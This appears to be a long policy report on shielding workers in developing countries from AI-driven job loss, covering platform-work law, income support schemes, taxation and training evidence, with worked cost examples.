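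Ravi Shankar, the head of the data company Objectways, expects robots to take over some jobs and free people for "better things". Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, another data company, imagines a welder in India managing a robot welder in Prague. Ponni has made flower garlands on a Bengaluru roadside for a decade and has also been paid to wear a phone on her forehead. She thinks the next generation of people doing similar work "will face a problem".

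If Ponni refused to be filmed, the buyer would film someone else. She would lose the fee without delaying any robots that might do her work cheaply. Any later loss would fall on all garland makers, including those who were never paid for filming, so they could protect themselves only by bargaining as a group.

### The ILO's new standard

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, will bind only countries that ratify it. It can't take effect until 12 months after two countries have ratified it, so June 2027 is the earliest possible date. Governments must submit it to their national authorities within 12 months of adoption, but the National Law Review points out that submitting a treaty is not ratifying it. In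 September, unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their labour minister, according to *Mauritius*, from BWI, an international federation of construction unions.

The Convention covers both employees and self-employed people, whether they ride a motorcycle or label data online. Governments can exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the Convention doesn't make every rider an employee. Governments must, however, make sure that the facts of the work decide a person's status. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) argues that control through ratings, pricing and account closures can count as evidence of employment, whatever the contract calls the worker. De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the workers'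 side in the negotiations.

Platforms will have to tell workers, before they start, how automated systems monitor them and affect their access to work. Workers can ask for a written explanation when software makes a significant decision against them. They can also ask for a review if the platform withholds their pay or suspends or closes their account, and people must have an "appropriate" part in the process. A rider whose orders halve because the software moved him down the queue may therefore be entitled to an explanation but not to a review. Governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and companies are likely to cite this protection when riders ask how the ranking works.

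The financial guarantees depend on employment status. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, excluding tips, and compensation for their expenses in line with national law. For the self-employed, governments need only consider setting a minimum, so the rider earning 72 cents an hour might gain nothing. He must have the same access to social security as other self-employed people, but this helps him little in a country where they have none.

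Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) calls the treaty a major step, but notes that negotiators ran out of time to finish the detailed guidance meant to accompany it. Counterview (2026) reports that the Indian union GIPSWU called it a "compromised text" that leaves too much power with platforms. The United States voted against the treaty because it opposed prescriptive, binding rules in a fast-changing part of the economy. India's government abstained, although the country's employer and worker delegates voted in favour.

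The Convention could also help people who film themselves. A contributor who gets paid tasks through an app that automatically checks her recordings plausibly counts as a platform worker. She could then ask to see her personal data and have it erased, and the company couldn't reuse it in ways that conflict with her rights under the Convention. A factory employee who wears a camera for her usual employer would have a much weaker claim.

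### Rules in force now

India's national law, the Code on Social Security, took effect in November 2025 and covers welfare but not pay or algorithms. Business Standard's *Gig workers' social security* (2026) reports that platforms will have to contribute 1 to 2 percent of their turnover, capped at 5 percent of what they pay workers. As of 10 November 2026, the government had not announced the rate or the start date. To qualify for benefits, a worker needs 90 days in a financial year with one platform or 120 days across several, so a rider with 80 days on one app and 35 on another would not be eligible.

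The state of Karnataka, which includes Bengaluru, goes much further. Its *Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025* covers eight kinds of service, including rides, deliveries and health care. Contracts must list every ground for closing an account. A platform must give written reasons and 14 days' notice before blocking a worker, even temporarily, unless the case involves bodily harm. A worker can complain to the platform's internal committee, which has 14 days to respond, and then to a state board.

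The Act gives workers a limited right to information. Platforms must tell workers how to ask about the automated systems that affect their fares and ratings, but the Act leaves what workers will be told to later rules.

The speed of an appeal matters a great deal to a worker without savings. If an app blocks the hypothetical rider, he loses $12 a day in fares and saves $3.20 in fuel and repairs, leaving him $8.80 a day worse off. If the block lasts 12 working days, he loses about $106, and winning the appeal won't recover it unless the platform has to compensate him.

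Enforcement is the Act's main weakness. The fine for a first contravention is at most 5,000 rupees, which is what Sriramyachandra earns for 20 hours of video. Later contraventions carry fines of up to 100,000 rupees. These fines might deter a large company if the state counted each wrongly closed account as a separate contravention, but not if it treated a whole policy as one.

The platforms are also challenging the law in court, arguing that it conflicts with the national Code (Siddesh, *Swiggy, Zepto, others move Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Welfare Act*). In July 2026 the court refused to suspend the Act, but it barred the state from taking coercive steps against Zomato, Swiggy and other challengers until the next hearing, provided they deposited the welfare fee they owed (Siddesh, *Gig Workers Act*). Uber then brought its own challenge and got the same protection (Siddesh,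 *Uber moves Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Act*).

Among other Indian states, Rajasthan has an earlier law with weaker rules on algorithms, while Jharkhand's law includes minimum pay linked to the time and distance of each task, according to Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws*. Linking the minimum to distance means that it rises along with the rider's fuel costs.

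Chile abstained on the Convention but has had its own platform law, Law 21.431, since September 2022. Self-employed platform workers must earn at least 20 percent more than the hourly minimum wage for the time they spend on a job. The extra 20 percent makes up for waiting only if workers are busy at least 83 percent of the time, because 1.2 × 0.83 is about 1. A rider who is busy 60 percent of the time could legally earn as little as 72 percent of the minimum wage for his hours online, before paying for fuel. Platforms must also give 30 days' written notice before ending an arrangement with someone who has worked through them for six months.

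Tan presents Malaysia's Gig Workers Act, in force since March 2026, as a model because it brings gig workers into the national social security scheme without making them employees. Platforms deduct the contribution, 1.25 percent of a worker's earnings, from each payment. Workers can take disputes to a special tribunal.

| Rule | Who it covers | Explanation and appeal | Contributions | Enforcement |
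|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Platform workers of any status, in countries that ratify | Written explanation; review of withheld pay and blocked accounts | Same access to social security as others of the same status | Left to each country; not yet in force |
| India's national Code | Gig workers who meet the 90- or 120-day threshold | None for decisions by software | Platform pays 1–2% of turnover; rate not yet set | New national board monitors schemes |
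| Karnataka | Workers in eight kinds of platform service | Written reasons, 14 days' notice, company committee, then state board | Platform pays 1–5% of each payout | Small fines, partly on hold in court |
| Chile | Employed and self-employed platform workers | Complaints channel; 30 days' notice after six months | Self-employed workers pay through tax on their fees | Labour inspectorate and courts |
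| Malaysia | Gig workers, without making them employees | Complaint to the company, then a tribunal | Worker pays 1.25% of earnings | Labour department and tribunal |

The basis for a contribution matters as much as the percentage. Business Standard's *Turnover-linked levy could be fairer for gig workers than payouts* (2026) warns that charging platforms for each transaction could burden them very unevenly. Suppose a food app has $100 in turnover and pays its riders $30. A fee of 1 percent of payouts costs it 30 cents, or 0.3 percent of turnover. A ride app that passes $90 to drivers and has only its $10 commission as turnover owes 90 cents, or 9 percent of turnover. Either company may recover the fee by cutting workers' fares. For the invented rider, a 5 percent fee passed on in full would cost 60 cents a day, or 8 percent of his net pay. He would gain only if the benefits it paid for were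 worth more to him than that.

### Voluntary standards, binding rules and their costs

A company can improve working conditions long before a law takes effect. Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In its 2024 ratings for India, two companies earned a point for guaranteeing workers the local minimum wage after costs, but no platform scored above six. A company that pays for waiting time has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and it can drop the policy in a bad year. Drivers can't count on Grab's case-by-case relief for borrowers either.

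Binding rules apply to every competitor, but they can also have drawbacks for workers. The best evidence comes from the United States, where Seattle set a minimum payment for each delivery in January 2024. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (2025), by the economists Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak, found that pay per delivery rose, but tips fell, and regular drivers made fewer deliveries and spent more time waiting. Their monthly earnings didn't rise. In the formula above, fares per hour of delivering went up while the share of time spent delivering went down.

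New York City's minimum pay also accounts for waiting time, which gives companies a reason to reduce it. Some responded by limiting who could log in. Riders who get a slot earn more, and the others have to find different work. In a city with few formal jobs, many of them would probably go back to waiting at a motorcycle taxi stand. Results could also differ in most developing countries because tips are a smaller part of pay there. A government considering a pay floor should try it in one city first and track what happens to the riders who can no longer log in.

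Rules on information and appeals carry less of this risk, because they don't raise the price of a delivery by much. A ministry could start by requiring a weekly statement of each worker's fares and hours online, a written reason for every blocked account, and a decision on each appeal by a person within a few days. It could also make platforms repay lost earnings when they block someone by mistake. Platforms will object that notice periods let fraudsters keep working. Immediate suspension followed by a quick review would address that better than Karnataka's 14 days' notice, as long as the company repays workers it wrongly suspends.

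## Protecting the incomes of workers without formal contracts

Unemployment insurance relies on employers to deduct contributions from wages and keep records that can later be used to prove a worker had a job and lost it. A market tailor has no employer to do either. When customers leave him for a cheaper shop, he can't prove that he has lost work, and he has usually lost only part of it.

Paying for benefits out of wages can also keep workers informal. The Center for Global Development argues that this practice makes formal workers expensive to employ, so employers hire off the books or not at all. Suppose a job pays $200 a month and contributions add $50, so the employer spends $250. A worker who doubts that she will ever collect a pension may prefer $220 off the books, which saves the employer $30.

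### Who has protection now

About 1.6 billion workers in low- and middle-income countries have no social protection, according to the World Bank, and another 400 million would get too little to keep them out of poverty after losing a job. In many of these countries, 60 to 80 percent of workers are outside formal social insurance. Worldwide, 70 percent of formal workers and 37 percent of informal workers contribute to at least one scheme, but it may be a pension that pays nothing when they lose work.

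The World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025* (2025) counts 4.7 billion people in social protection programmes. The Bank's 2026 report calls them workers, but the world has only about 3.6 billion workers. The 4.7 billion also includes people such as pensioners.

The Bank wants governments to separate benefits from particular jobs and extend them gradually. They would start where administration is easiest, with formal employees, large firms and big platforms, and then add the workers most exposed to AI. That order is practical, but it reaches day labourers and street traders late, and displaced workers are likely to crowd into their trades. A ministry that follows it also needs a way to pay people who never enrolled.

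| Option | Who it can reach | What starts a payment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account that follows the worker | People who can save | The worker withdraws savings | Good on enrolment, thin on replacing lost income |
| Subsidised voluntary insurance | People who join and keep paying | A claim, or a measured fall in earnings | Thin for lost informal work |
| Platform levy | Platform workers | Depends on the benefit | Too new to judge |
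| Public work guarantee | Adults who can do manual work | Asking for work | Decades of use in India, with less work than promised |
| Cash for poor households | Households that officials identify as poor | A poverty score or a crisis | Strong |
| Basic income | Everyone in an area | Nothing, since payments are regular | One large, long trial |

### Accounts and insurance

Rwanda's EjoHeza is a voluntary savings scheme that people can use by phone. Each account is tied to a national digital ID, so a taxi driver who takes a job in a shop keeps the same account. EjoHeza sets no minimum contribution, which suits people with irregular earnings, and the government pays the running costs. The scheme took five years to reach 3 million savers.

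Workers with individual savings accounts mostly get back what they put in. A trader who saves $2 a month has $24 after a year, perhaps enough to live on for a week or two. Chile supplements individual accounts with a shared fund, which helps workers with small balances, but its scheme covers only employees with contracts.

Insurance spreads the cost of lost work across everyone who joins. If a scheme pays $75 a month for six months to anyone who loses work, and 3 percent of workers do so each year, the average payout is 3 percent of $450, or $13.50 per worker a year. If joining is voluntary, people who expect trouble are the most likely to join. If they are three times as likely to lose work, the scheme has to charge $40.50 a year to cover its payouts, which drives away people with safer jobs. A subsidy can keep some of them in. Costa Rica pays part of self-employed workers' pension contributions,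 and Thailand subsidises premiums for informal workers who join a pension scheme. Old age is easier to insure than lost work, though, because a person's birth date is easier to check than whether they have lost work.

Apps make insurance simpler because they record earnings. The rider in the previous section takes in $12 a day in fares, or $3,600 over 300 working days, so a $13.50 premium is less than 0.4 percent of that. Karnataka's levy of 1 to 5 percent could cover the premium and leave plenty for accidents and pensions, but it would not help workers who aren't hired through apps, such as most masons.

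#### Paying when a whole trade loses income

The World Bank also proposes triggering support automatically, for example when unemployment claims rise sharply within an occupation. Its model is a programme in the Sahel that releases cash when early-warning indicators point to a climate shock. The Bank reports that timely support improved consumption and income in Niger.

Unemployment claims would work as a trigger for payments to call centre staff, but informal workers don't file claims, so their trigger has to be based on earnings. In the invented town with 100 tailors, average weekly earnings fell from $100 to $74 after the cutting machine arrived, and nobody became unemployed. A scheme could pay every registered tailor half the amount by which the average falls below $90. Each tailor would get $8 a week, or $800 a week in total, and none would have to prove a personal loss.

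The drawback is that a tailor with no customers gets the same $8 as a busy one. Tailors also have a reason to understate their earnings in the survey, so the scheme would need to check their answers against the prices customers report paying. Insurers use the same principle for drought, but rainfall is much easier to measure than a trade's income.

### India's work guarantee

A public work guarantee avoids the problem of proof because it pays anyone who does manual work at a low wage, and people with better options stay away. The best-known one began in India in 2006 under a law called MGNREGA, which India replaced on 1 July 2026 with a scheme called VB-G RAM G.

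The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA* sets out the new terms. Each rural household is entitled to 125 days of work a year instead of 100, but the scheme pauses for 60 days in peak sowing and harvest seasons so that farmers can find labourers. The central government used to pay the whole wage bill, but most states now pay 40 percent of the cost. The central government also sets each state's allocation by formula instead of by the state's own labour budget.

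The funding formula probably matters more than the extra 25 days of work. *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework* (Nair, 2026) describes the change as a shift away from a demand-driven scheme. If a factory closes and 50,000 more people ask for work, a demand-driven scheme sends that state more money, whereas under a fixed allocation the state has to find the money itself or turn people away. Activists quoted in *States may have to bear up to 90% of VB-GRAMG cost* (Nitnaware) say that states might pay nearly 90 percent of the bill for a full 125 days. Even if they don't, Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, expects the states' costs to rise about fourfold, to 353 billion rupees.

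Households in the old scheme never averaged its full 100 days of work either. They averaged 43 days in 2025–26, and the yearly average had stayed between 38 and 52 since 2008–09, according to The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026).

The new scheme started badly. In July 2026 it provided 76.7 million days of work, half the 153.3 million of July 2025, and the number of participating households fell from 14.2 million to 6.9 million, according to Outlook India's *India's Rural Jobs Plunge Under New Scheme* (2026). The government replied that it had offered work to more than 98 percent of households that asked. Both claims can be true, because people who hear that there is no work may not ask for it. Officials attributed the drop to the sowing-season pause, delays in switching schemes and changes in migration, Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) reported.

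Work picked up after that. The total had reached 316.9 million days by 24 September, according to IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). That implies about 4.4 million days of work per calendar day in August and September, up from 2.5 million in July, although late entries for July may explain some of the rise. IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026) covers an official statement from October, but the statement repeated the September total, so it doesn't show whether the recovery continued. It put the number of households at 22.3 million, an average of about 14 days of work each.

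India's rural work guarantee could help a village bricklayer's helper who no longer gets work from a contractor. It pays an average of 283 rupees a day, and women make up 62 percent of participants. Because it covers only rural areas, it offers nothing to a call centre clerk in Bengaluru, nor does it help people who can't do heavy work. To absorb job losses from AI, a work guarantee would have to include cities and have a budget that grows with demand.

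### Long-run cash payments in Kenya

The largest trial of a basic income began in rural Kenya before the pandemic, with money from the charity GiveDirectly. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes the design, which covered 295 villages and 14,474 households. Researchers assigned villages at random:

- In 44 villages, every adult gets about $0.75 a day for 12 years, roughly $23 a month.
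- In 80 villages, adults got payments for two years.
- In 71 villages, they got a lump sum.
- In 100 comparison villages, they got nothing.

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income* that the 12-year payments led to more businesses with higher revenues and net revenues, mostly outside farming. People didn't work less overall, which answers a common objection to a basic income, but they did move from wage work to self-employment.

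Lump sums did at least as well as the 12-year payments. The two-year payments did noticeably less, even though villages in both monthly groups had received the same amount by then. Banerjee and colleagues think this is because starting a business takes a large sum. People whose payments will soon end have to save some of the money, but someone who expects ten more years of payments can put this month's money into a sewing machine.

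For a worker who has lost a job, this suggests that six monthly payments would feed the family but might not start a new trade. A ministry could let workers choose to take all $450 at once. The risk is that recipients then open the same kind of stall in the same market.

*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that people receiving a universal basic income suffered less hunger, sickness and depression during the pandemic than people in comparison villages, though the differences were modest. Recipients still lost the extra income from the businesses they had started, since the payments could not bring back customers.

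Cash also helps the people who sell to recipients. The World Bank estimates that each dollar transferred to poor families adds $2.50 to the local economy. Dennis Egger and colleagues found a multiplier of about that size in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), after GiveDirectly gave roughly $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in Kenya. Prices hardly rose. But in both Kenyan trials the money came from outside the country. A government that raises the money through taxes reduces spending elsewhere, so its multiplier would be smaller.

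### A budget for 10 million workers

Suppose a low-income country has 10 million workers and 3 percent of them, or 300,000, lose their work in a year. For the table, suppose also that job losses are spread evenly across rich and poor workers, and that wages are 60 percent of the cost of public works, with tools, materials and staff making up the rest.

| Scheme | Yearly cost | Displaced workers reached | What each gets in six months |
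|---|---|---|---|
| Six payments of $75 to each displaced worker | $135 million | 300,000 | $450 |
| The same payments, through insurance covering 15 percent of workers | $20 million | 45,000 | $450 |
| 100 days of public work at $4.50 a day | $225 million | Up to 300,000 | $450 |
| $20 a month to the poorest fifth of workers | $480 million | 60,000 | $120 |
| $10 a month to every worker | $1.2 billion | 300,000 | $60 |

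The insurance looks cheap because it misses 255,000 of the 300,000 people who lost work. Direct payments look like the best value, but only if the ministry can identify those people. If it accepts applications without proof and pays one person who hasn't lost work for each one who has, the cost doubles to $270 million. The public work budget could also double, because the program may attract underemployed people too.

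Paying everyone costs about nine times as much as paying only displaced workers, and gives each displaced worker less than a seventh as much. However, it doesn't require workers to prove they were displaced, and it also reaches the stallholders who lose customers when displaced workers set up next to them.

If the country has 25 million people and an output of $1,000 per person, $135 million is about 0.5 percent of national income and $1.2 billion is 4.8 percent. Low-income countries spend 1.6 percent of national income on all social protection, according to the World Bank, so adding a universal payment of even $10 a month would quadruple that spending. A ministry with a small budget should probably pay cash to groups it can identify, such as former staff of a closed call centre, and offer public work to people it can't identify.

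### Finding poor households with phone data

Cash for the poor requires a list of poor people, which many countries lack. Phone records can substitute for one:

1. Researchers survey a sample of households and measure how much each consumes.
2. They match the answers to phone records, such as how often people call and top up.
3. A machine learning model learns which patterns of phone use go with low consumption.
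4. The model scores every subscriber, and the programme pays those with the lowest scores by mobile money.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo ran Novissi, an emergency cash programme for informal workers, and used satellite images to find poor areas. It could act quickly because mobile money was already widespread. The usual alternative was to pay everyone in selected districts, which misses poor people elsewhere.

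*Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (2022), by Emily Aiken and colleagues, found that Novissi's method reduced the number of poor people missed by 4 to 21 percent. The World Bank's report cites this range as an impossible "421 percent" because the dash has dropped out. If choosing by district missed 50 of every 100 poor people, choosing by phone data would miss between 40 and 48. That improvement is modest but useful in an emergency.

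In Bangladesh, the government and GiveDirectly tried to find the poorest 21 percent of 106,000 households, or about 22,000. The researchers measured consumption in 5,000 households and compared phone data with a survey of what each household owned.

| Method | Share of poor households found | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Asset survey | 52% | 11,600 |
| Phone data | 32% | 7,100 |
| Random choice | 21% | 4,700 |

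The model used more than 1,500 measures of phone use, but these weren't closely related to poverty. Some poor households had no SIM card or often changed numbers, and researchers couldn't link 6 percent of households to any phone records. Only 45 percent of households thought the method was fair.

The two countries' results are more consistent than they seem, because phone data did worse than household visits in both. Aiken and colleagues also estimated that phone data in Togo would have missed 9 to 35 percent more poor people than a full household registry, which the country did not have. Togo's programme looked successful because the realistic alternative there was cruder than a registry.

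Visiting households to survey their assets costs money that could go to recipients. On the Bangladeshi figures, using phone data instead would get more money to the poor only if the survey took more than 38 percent of the budget. If each visit cost $5 and phone data were free, the survey would exceed that share when payments were below about $62 per household. Phone data therefore suit small emergency payments, while a programme paying $450 would do better to pay for visits.

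Neither method is designed to find people who have just lost work. A dismissed clerk still owns a refrigerator, and her last six months of phone records look like those of someone with a salary. A programme for displaced workers needs to let anyone apply, as well as using scores, and it needs staff who can correct mistakes quickly. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated system in the Netherlands wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, and some lost their jobs or went bankrupt. A poor family in a country with weaker courts would have even less chance of getting such an error corrected.

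### Raising the money

Finance ministries could redirect only a small part of the subsidies that the World Bank mentions when it calls the cost of wider protection "manageable". The Bank puts subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing at 8 percent of world output, but *Detox Development*, its 2023 study of them, put direct government spending at about $1.25 trillion a year, just over 1 percent of world output. Most of the rest is damage, such as air pollution, that users don't pay for. Cutting fuel subsidies also hurts some of the workers the money is meant to help. If fuel prices rose by 20 percent, the delivery rider would pay 48 cents more a day, or 7 percent of his net income.

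The Center for Global Development proposes funding basic benefits from broad taxes instead of payroll contributions, so that employers pay nothing extra per worker. It expects resistance from public-sector unions, from formal workers who have paid contributions for years, and from the agencies that run the current schemes. A government could reduce the opposition by honouring the benefits people have already earned.

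#### Taxing robots

A robot tax would raise money from firms that replace workers with machines and would slightly slow that replacement. A 10 percent tax on the $40,000 machine described earlier would raise its break-even wage from about $6.30 to $6.75 an hour, so it would protect only workers who earn between those amounts. A country whose firms bought 1,000 such machines a year would collect $4 million a year, or 3 percent of the $135 million above. Poor countries have few robots to tax, and in Viet Nam robots created more formal jobs than they destroyed.

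The economic case for a robot tax is mostly a case for a temporary one. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modelled the American economy and concluded that a tax is worthwhile until today's routine workers, who can't easily change occupation, have retired, and that the best rate after that is zero. A simpler first step is to stop subsidising automation. South Korea's 2017 reform, often called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automated equipment.

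#### Taxing AI companies based abroad

The companies that earn the most from AI are mainly American and Chinese. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or another fixed base there. An AI company in California can sell subscriptions in Zambia without such a base, so critics argue that Zambia can't tax the company's profits.

A government may be unable to tax a foreign company's profits, but it can tax the company's sales. It can require foreign companies to charge value-added tax on what they sell to its residents, as many governments already do, or it can tax their revenue. In December 2024 Kenya introduced a tax on foreign digital companies that works out at 3 percent of their sales in the country. Such taxes invite retaliation, and India dropped its 6 percent levy on foreign companies' online advertising in 2025 during trade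 talks with the United States. Governments are also negotiating a United Nations tax convention that could give countries more rights to tax digital services.

The larger problem is that poor countries spend little on AI. If residents of the example country bought $50 million of foreign AI services a year, a 16 percent value-added tax and a 3 percent revenue tax would together raise $9.5 million. Customers, including small businesses whose use of AI the government wants to encourage, would probably pay much of this tax. Most of the $135 million would have to come from ordinary taxes or, in the poorest countries, from aid.

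### Slowing automation in particular jobs

An employer who automates compares the machine's cost with wages and ignores what happens to the workers afterwards. When the saving is small, the country as a whole can lose. The $40,000 machine costs $15,100 a year and replaces 2,400 hours of work that would cost $15,600 at $6.50 an hour, so the employer saves only $500. If the workers then find jobs at $5 an hour for the same number of hours, they lose $3,600 in total. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines like this "so-so technologies" because they displace people without raising productivity much.

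The case for delay is weaker when the saving is large. If the workers earned $10 an hour and could find other work at $7.50, the employer would save $8,900 and the workers would lose $6,000. Blocking the machine would waste the $2,900 difference. It would be better to let the employer buy it and compensate the workers, but without contracts they have no right to compensation.

Delaying automation also costs customers money. In the town with 100 tailors, banning the cutting machine would have cost customers more than it saved the tailors. In export industries, a ban could send orders to a country without one, and the workers would lose their jobs anyway. For such reasons, the Center for Global Development considers preserving jobs the wrong starting point and would rather give workers benefits they can take from job to job. This is a good approach for countries that already have such benefits,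 but most informal workers would have to wait years for them.

Until then, a government could limit the pace of automation in a few large occupations where it already issues licences. Suppose a city has 10,000 taxi drivers, 6 percent of them leave the trade each year, and a driverless car does the work of two drivers. The city could license 300 driverless cars a year without pushing out any current driver, if demand held steady. Young people would still lose a way into the trade, and passengers would get cheaper rides later than they otherwise would. The limit should therefore have an end date, and the city should use the time to enrol drivers in a scheme that pays them if they lose work.

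Licences can't protect workers at a call centre whose clients are abroad. If an American retailer replaces its agents in Manila with software, no Philippine rule applies to the decision, so the government can only prepare payments for those workers in advance. For dangerous work such as sewer cleaning, governments should instead use public money to introduce machines sooner and provide an income for the people they replace.

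## Training workers as tasks change

A payment can support a displaced worker for six months, but governments usually fund training to teach him a new trade. The World Bank alone put $9 billion into 93 skills programmes between 2002 and 2012, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Tackling Youth Unemployment*. Results have ranged from large gains to almost none. Before paying for a course, a ministry should find out which tasks are growing, whether anyone will pay for the skill, who will lose income while training and how graduates will prove what they know.

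### Choosing a skill people will pay for

In the hypothetical town with 100 tailors, a machine took over pattern-cutting. If demand is inelastic, running the machine takes only about 120 hours of work a week, or two to three full-time jobs, so a course that trained 30 people to run it would produce more than ten operators for each job. A course in altering and mending clothes might be more useful, if customers would pay for more of that work.

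Vocational colleges are often slow to notice such changes. The World Bank finds that colleges in developing countries often have curriculums five to ten years out of date and weak or no links to employers. It suggests that low-income countries start by surveying employers regularly and reviewing job advertisements. Both methods miss most informal work, so a ministry should also ask, say, 50 small contractors which jobs they turned down last month because they lacked a skilled worker, and what they would have paid that worker.

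Courses in AI are popular. In Kenya, more than 78,000 learners at vocational colleges have achieved what the World Bank calls "AI fluency" through short bootcamps. In South Africa, the training company ALX has helped 85 percent of its graduates find work. Neither figure measures how much the courses helped, since keen students might have found jobs anyway. The Bank also cites American research in which workers who learned skills they could use in many jobs earned significantly more than those who trained for AI-intensive occupations. An electrician would probably gain more from learning to read circuit diagrams than from taking a course on chatbots.

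### What trials of training have found

The best comparison of classroom and workplace training comes from Uganda. Alfonsi, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling Youth Unemployment*, followed 1,700 young workers and 1,500 firms for four years, in a setting where youth unemployment was above 60 percent. Working with the charity BRAC, they randomly offered applicants either six months at a vocational college or six months' training in a firm, which received a wage subsidy. A comparison group got neither offer.

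Both kinds of training taught similar amounts of trade skill and raised employment. The firm trainees' gains came sooner but faded, while the college trainees' gains lasted. An earlier version of the paper estimated that earnings rose by an average of 34 percent for college trainees and 20 percent for firm trainees. College cost about $470 a person, and the subsidy was about $50 a month. For someone who would otherwise have averaged $30 a month, a 34 percent rise is about $10 a month, so it takes nearly four years to earn back the $470.

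In *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017), David McKenzie reviewed trials of vocational training and found that it typically put only about two more people in work for every 100 offered a place. At $470 a place, each extra job would cost $23,500. In Turkey, Sarojini Hirshleifer and colleagues studied nearly 6,000 unemployed applicants for training and found an average effect on employment close to zero. Trainees got somewhat better jobs in the first year, but that advantage had disappeared after three years.

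The Ugandan trainees could choose among trades in high demand, which may partly explain why they did better. They were also young and mostly out of work, so they gave up little income to attend. The results may not apply to older workers who already have a trade and children to support.

Evidence on apprenticeships is just as mixed. In Ghana, Morgan Hardy and colleagues found that a government apprenticeship programme moved young people out of wage work and into self-employment, where their profits didn't make up for the wages they lost. Apprentices who trained with the most experienced or most profitable masters earned more. In Côte d'Ivoire, Bruno Crépon and Patrick Premand found in a trial that a programme combining a workshop placement with classroom teaching raised young people's earnings. A ministry that subsidises apprenticeships should therefore choose the masters carefully, because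 only paying for more places could fill a crowded trade with badly taught beginners.

### Proving a skill to a stranger

Alfonsi and colleagues explain the college trainees' lasting advantage with a model of how people move between unemployment and better or worse jobs. College trainees received more job offers when they were out of work, probably because they had a certificate. A firm trainee might weld just as well, but without a certificate, other employers wouldn't know it.

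Suppose jobs last a year on average, and an unemployed welder has a 10 percent chance of finding one each month. She waits about ten months between jobs and works 55 percent of the time. If a certificate raises her monthly chance to 15 percent without changing her skill, the wait falls to under seven months and she works 64 percent of the time.

A South African trial measured the effect of certifying workers' skills without training them. Eliana Carranza and colleagues tested jobseekers' skills and gave some of them a report they could show to employers. Their employment rose by about 17 percent and their earnings by about a third. Others got the same results in a form that employers had little reason to trust, and gained less. The tests covered general skills, such as numeracy and communication, so the effect could differ for a trade such as bricklaying.

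Certifying people who already know a trade is much cheaper than training them again. The World Bank recommends this approach, called recognition of prior learning, together with short qualifications that workers can add to over time. To be certified, a mason with 15 years' experience could spend a day building a corner and an arch in front of two examiners. Contractors need to trust the examiners to fail weak candidates, because a certificate that everyone gets doesn't help them tell who is skilled.

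A certificate helps most when a worker deals with strangers. A mason's neighbours can see the walls he has built, but a large builder or a household in another city can't. Street traders would gain little from a certificate because customers judge them by their goods.

### Who pays and who loses income

The World Bank's data on midcareer training cover people aged 35 to 44 in high-income countries. In most of these countries, employers pay for the largest share of this training, and public employment agencies usually pay for little. The data show that adult training depends heavily on having an employer, which self-employed workers lack, but they can't show how much training informal workers get.

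Even formal employers hesitate to teach widely useful skills, such as welding, because workers who learn them may leave for a competitor. They prefer to teach skills that only they can use. Some countries respond by making employers share the cost of training. South Africa charges employers a levy for training funds, and Brazil's industrial training service, SENAI, designs courses with industry and enrols 2.2 million students a year. Neither arrangement does much for informal workers, such as roadside motorcycle repairers, unless the training service reserves places for them.

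Public money is scarce too. High-income countries spend up to 0.35 percent of national income on all labour market programmes, upper-middle-income countries spend less than 0.10 percent, and poorer countries spend even less. The hypothetical country in the previous section had an output of $25 billion, and 300,000 of its workers lost their work in a year. Even if it spent 0.10 percent of output, or $25 million, entirely on training, it could buy only about 53,000 places at $470 each.

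For an adult with a family, the earnings lost during training can exceed the fee. Suppose a mason's helper earns $90 a month and could earn $120 as a tiler. The table shows how long he would need to recover his costs.

| Course | Cost to him | Payback if he gets tiling work | Average payback if half of graduates do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months full-time, $470 fee | $1,010 | 34 months | 67 months |
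| Six months full-time, free | $540 | 18 months | 36 months |
| Evenings, $470 fee | $470 | 16 months | 31 months |

A free full-time course can cost a worker more in lost earnings than an evening course costs in fees, so making courses free is not enough for people who are already working. Evening classes, one-week modules in the slack season or cash support during training would remove more of the cost. Workshop masters also lose working time when they train apprentices. Many in West Africa make up for it by charging apprentices a fee or paying them little, which keeps the poorest out.

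### When AI lowers the skill a job needs

AI can also change how much skill a trade requires. In the tailors' town, the cutting machine allowed people who had never learned to cut to enter the trade. An app that only writes bills and orders spare parts would instead raise the skill required in motorcycle repair, because mechanics would spend more of the day on diagnosis and beginners would find it harder to be useful.

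A background paper commissioned by the World Bank, *Generative AI and the Global Redistribution of Expertise* (Gmyrek, Segura, Winkler and Yu, 2026), estimates how much expertise occupations would still require after generative AI automates some of their tasks. The Bank used this work to list occupations that could become easier to enter, such as pharmacists, town planners and hotel receptionists. Hardly any are manual trades. But the list includes only occupations that employ a smaller share of people in poorer countries than in rich ones. It would probably omit tailors and market traders even if AI made their work much easier to learn, so their absence is not evidence that AI won't affect them.

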